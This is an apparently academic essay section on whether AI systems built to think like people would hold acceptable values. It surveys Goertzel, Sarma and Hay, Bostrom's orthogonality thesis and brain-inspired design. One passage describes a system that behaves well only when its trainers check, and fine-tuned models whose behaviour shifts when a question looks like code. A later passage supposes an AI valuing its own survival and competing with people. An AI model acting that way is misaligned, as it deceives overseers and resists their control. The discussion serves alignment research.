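Some systems don't need to infer anyone's values. A hospital infusion pump delivers a drug at a set rate and can block any dose above a limit that a pharmacist has entered. A nurse can stop it by pressing a button. The pump has no concept of pain or poisoning, but within its job it does what patients would want.

People still have to supply the concepts. The pharmacist uses them to set the pump's limit, and the nurse uses them to notice when something is wrong. If neither foresees a problem, as when a limit meant for adults is applied to a child, the pump has no other way to detect it. Such cases become more common as a system's work becomes more varied. Rules and correction therefore work well for the bounded services that Drexler recommends, but less well for a general agent.

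A general system might also keep its own concepts and translate them into the user's. Takahashi (2026), in *Toward AI That Understands Self and Others*, argues that people already see different things in the same events, and that alignment should make their ways of seeing "processable" by one another rather than identical. He calls what disappears in translation "transformation loss". For example, a program might reduce a complicated load calculation to the advice not to put a piano upstairs. The homeowner can follow that advice, but she can't tell from it whether a heavy bookcase would be safe. The proposal is theoretical, and the system would still have to represent the user's concepts in order to translate into them.

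### Why human-like minds might have human values

The second claim starts from the fact that people are the only known example of general intelligence and mostly manage to live together. A survey of responses to the dangers of advanced AI (Yampolskiy, 2015) names human-like architectures and teaching values to AI systems as the most promising long-term approaches.

Mineault and colleagues argue from neuroscience that a system that copied the right features of the brain could explore the world fairly safely, understand what others mean and cooperate, as people do. People have these abilities partly because of the brain's structure and ways of learning, which evolution shaped so that they could learn from society and take part in it. However, Mineault and colleagues say it is very hard to predict which properties of the brain are critical for safety.

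Goertzel relies more on upbringing. In *Infusing Advanced AGIs with Human-Like Value Systems*, he proposes two theses about AGI, or artificial general intelligence, and he defends them at greater length in an essay for the IEET, the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies. His Value Learning Thesis concerns a system that meets three conditions:

- Its intelligence grows from below the human level to the human level.
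- Throughout that time, people teach it human values consistently and thoroughly, in real interactions.
- It has little computing power to spare beyond what it needs to do what its teachers ask.

Goertzel thinks such a system would very probably come to hold human values sincerely, because faking them would be harder. Human values are complicated, and sustained deception takes a lot of work. He adds that people who immerse themselves in a foreign culture often end up adopting it. He suggests that a human-like design might help, because people seem to use some of the same brain machinery to be themselves and to simulate others. This overlap saves effort, and it works best when a person shares values with whoever they are simulating.

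The argument omits an option that requires less computation than either sincerity or a complete pretence. A schoolboy who behaves well only when a teacher is in the room needs to know when he is being watched, but he doesn't need to keep up an elaborate set of lies. A system with little computing power might likewise learn a rule that satisfies its trainers in the situations they check and does something else elsewhere. Language models have already learned inconsistent behaviour of this kind. For example, models fine-tuned partly on insecure code gave harmless answers until a question looked like code.

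Goertzel was inspired by Richard Loosemore, who thinks that a capable AI would not respond to the instruction "maximise human happiness" by, say, putting everyone on a dopamine drip. He argues that an AI that misread people so badly would have failed at much simpler requests long before. This is a reasonable argument about understanding, but it is less reassuring about motivation, since an AI could know exactly what people mean and, like a confidence trickster, not share their aims.

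In his Value Evolution Thesis, Goertzel expects that if such a system then improves itself carefully, checking each change against its values, its descendants will resemble those of people who upgraded their own brains in the same way, provided that both regard a mind's patterns as more important than what it is made of. He expects neither group to keep today's values, which he accepts because human values have always changed. Someone who wants AI to preserve present values could therefore agree with the thesis and still be worried by it. In *Nine Ways to Bias Open-Source AGI Toward Friendliness*, Goertzel and Pitt (2012) also thought that no method was likely to guarantee friendliness to people.

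Sarma and Hay (2016), in *Mammalian Value Systems*, propose giving the system humanlike motives instead. They informally divide human values into three parts: values shared with other mammals, such as attachment, playfulness and anxiety; human cognition; and several thousand years of social and cultural evolution. A system that started with a rough version of the mammalian values could learn the rest by watching people, and might need fewer examples because its first guesses would be better.

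Sarma and Hay use the example of a household robot that correctly infers that the family cat is nutritious and cooks it. A robot with some model of attachment would have a reason to treat the cat differently from a chicken. But as they point out, the line between pets and food is far from obvious, and on a farm the same animal can be both. Mammalian attachment may explain why people love some animals, but not which ones they are willing to eat. The robot would have to learn that from the family or its culture.

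Sarma and Hay distinguish "anthropomorphic bias", the assumption that any AI will behave like a person, from "anthropomorphic design", which means deliberately building an AI that shares important features with the human mind. They do not claim that human-like thinking is enough to produce human-like values. A follow-up paper, *AI Safety and Reproducibility* (2017), suggests that such designs may also be easier to understand, which would improve cognitive compatibility even if it had no effect on the system's values. The paper also acknowledges major controversies in the sciences on which the proposal depends.

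### Intelligence, conflict and inherited vices

The orthogonality thesis is the best-known argument against expecting good values from intelligence alone. Bostrom (2012) defines it in *The Superintelligent Will* as the claim that a mind could in principle combine almost any degree of intelligence with almost any ultimate goal. He uses "intelligence" to mean skill at prediction, planning and choosing means to an end. A system could use that skill to count the grains of sand on a beach or to make as many paperclips as possible.

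Bostrom allows for some exceptions, such as a very simple system that may not have enough memory for complicated goals, or a mind that urgently wants to be stupid and so may not stay intelligent for long. He also considers the objection that a sufficiently intelligent mind would discover moral truths and feel bound by them. He answers that even if such truths exist, a system could be excellent at planning and still lack the faculty needed to grasp them. He borrows an example from the philosopher Derek Parfit, who imagined a man who cares about his future pains in the ordinary way unless they will fall on a Tuesday. He might book an agonising operation for next Tuesday to avoid a slight headache on Wednesday. This man might be irrational in some deeper sense, but he could plan as well as anyone.

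The orthogonality thesis counts against the idea that intelligent systems will automatically be good. It has less bearing on human-like systems, because two minds can be equally intelligent and think in completely different ways. Bostrom himself suggests that a digital mind copied from a human brain might inherit that person's motives, though copying or later improvements could corrupt them. He also notes that a combination of intelligence and goals can be logically possible without being easy to build. A defender of human-like design can therefore accept the thesis, as Sarma and Hay do.

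Bostrom compares the philosopher Hannah Arendt with the comedian Benny Hill. Their personalities seem vastly different, but their brains were nearly identical in structure, and their minds were very similar compared with the full range of possible minds. This offers some support for human-like design, since a system with a mind that similar to ours would be unlikely to care only about paperclips. But tyrants and their victims also have similar minds in this sense, so a human-like system could still have harmful values.

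People who think alike can disagree about what matters, and they can also come into conflict because they value the same thing. Sarma and Hay hope that many apparent conflicts of values are really conflicts between positions. If one friend wants Indian food and another wants Italian, they may find that one likes spice and the other likes noodles, and go to a Thai restaurant. But two patients who both want to live can't both receive the same kidney, however well they understand each other. An AI system that valued its own survival as people value theirs could compete with them in the same way. Bostrom points out that designers need not give a system this value, although a system with long-term goals may still have reason to preserve itself to achieve them.

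Human-like systems could also inherit human vices. Mineault and colleagues accept that a naive copy of the brain would reproduce war, favouritism towards one's own group and vulnerability to manipulation. They recommend copying selectively, for example by imitating how people perceive the world and cooperate but not their biases. This is sensible, but it gives up the claim that human-like thinking is enough, because the result then depends largely on what the designers choose to copy. Some features may also be hard to separate. For example, the ability to work out what others believe helps people both cooperate and deceive.

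### Four combinations of thinking and values

Thinking like a person is neither sufficient nor necessary for an AI system to have acceptable values, and the following table has an entry for every combination of the two. "Acceptable" here means acceptable to the people the system affects, not only to its user.

| | Acceptable values | Unacceptable values |
|---|---|---|
| **Thinks like a person** | A triage system that follows the nurse's own rule and puts breathing first | A tenant-screening program that follows the same steps as a landlord who rejects one ethnic group |
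| **Thinks unlike a person** | An infusion pump with a dose limit | The hospital algorithm that predicted patients' costs instead of their needs |

The two human-like systems are hypothetical, but developers could easily build them. Human-like thinking doesn't guarantee acceptable values, as the landlord's program shows, and isn't always necessary for them, as the pump shows. All four systems do narrow jobs. For general minds, the top row could hold exact copies of a kind person's brain and a cruel person's, though nobody can make such copies yet. Bostrom's paperclip maker would belong at the bottom right.

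A filled cell in the table shows that a combination is possible, not how common it is. Suppose developers built 100 human-like systems and 100 others. The table would look the same whether 90 of the first group and 30 of the second had acceptable values, or 50 of each did. But human-like design would make acceptable values much more likely in the first case and make no difference in the second.

Counting existing systems wouldn't show whether thinking like a person leads to valuing like one, because many systems that are unlike people are also simple. The pump is safe largely because it can do so little, and a general agent equally unlike a person could be far more dangerous. A fair comparison has to hold the system's task and abilities fixed while varying how closely it resembles people.

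Wynn and colleagues did this on a small scale. They gradually moved each language model's table of similarities towards people's. As the match increased, the learning program earned higher rewards and took fewer immoral actions. But the researchers supplied the ratings, so the experiment tested how well a program learns the values it is taught, not which values a human-like system would develop. To test that, researchers could train general systems on the same data, vary only how closely they think like people, and then compare their choices in situations where the training had not specified which values to follow.
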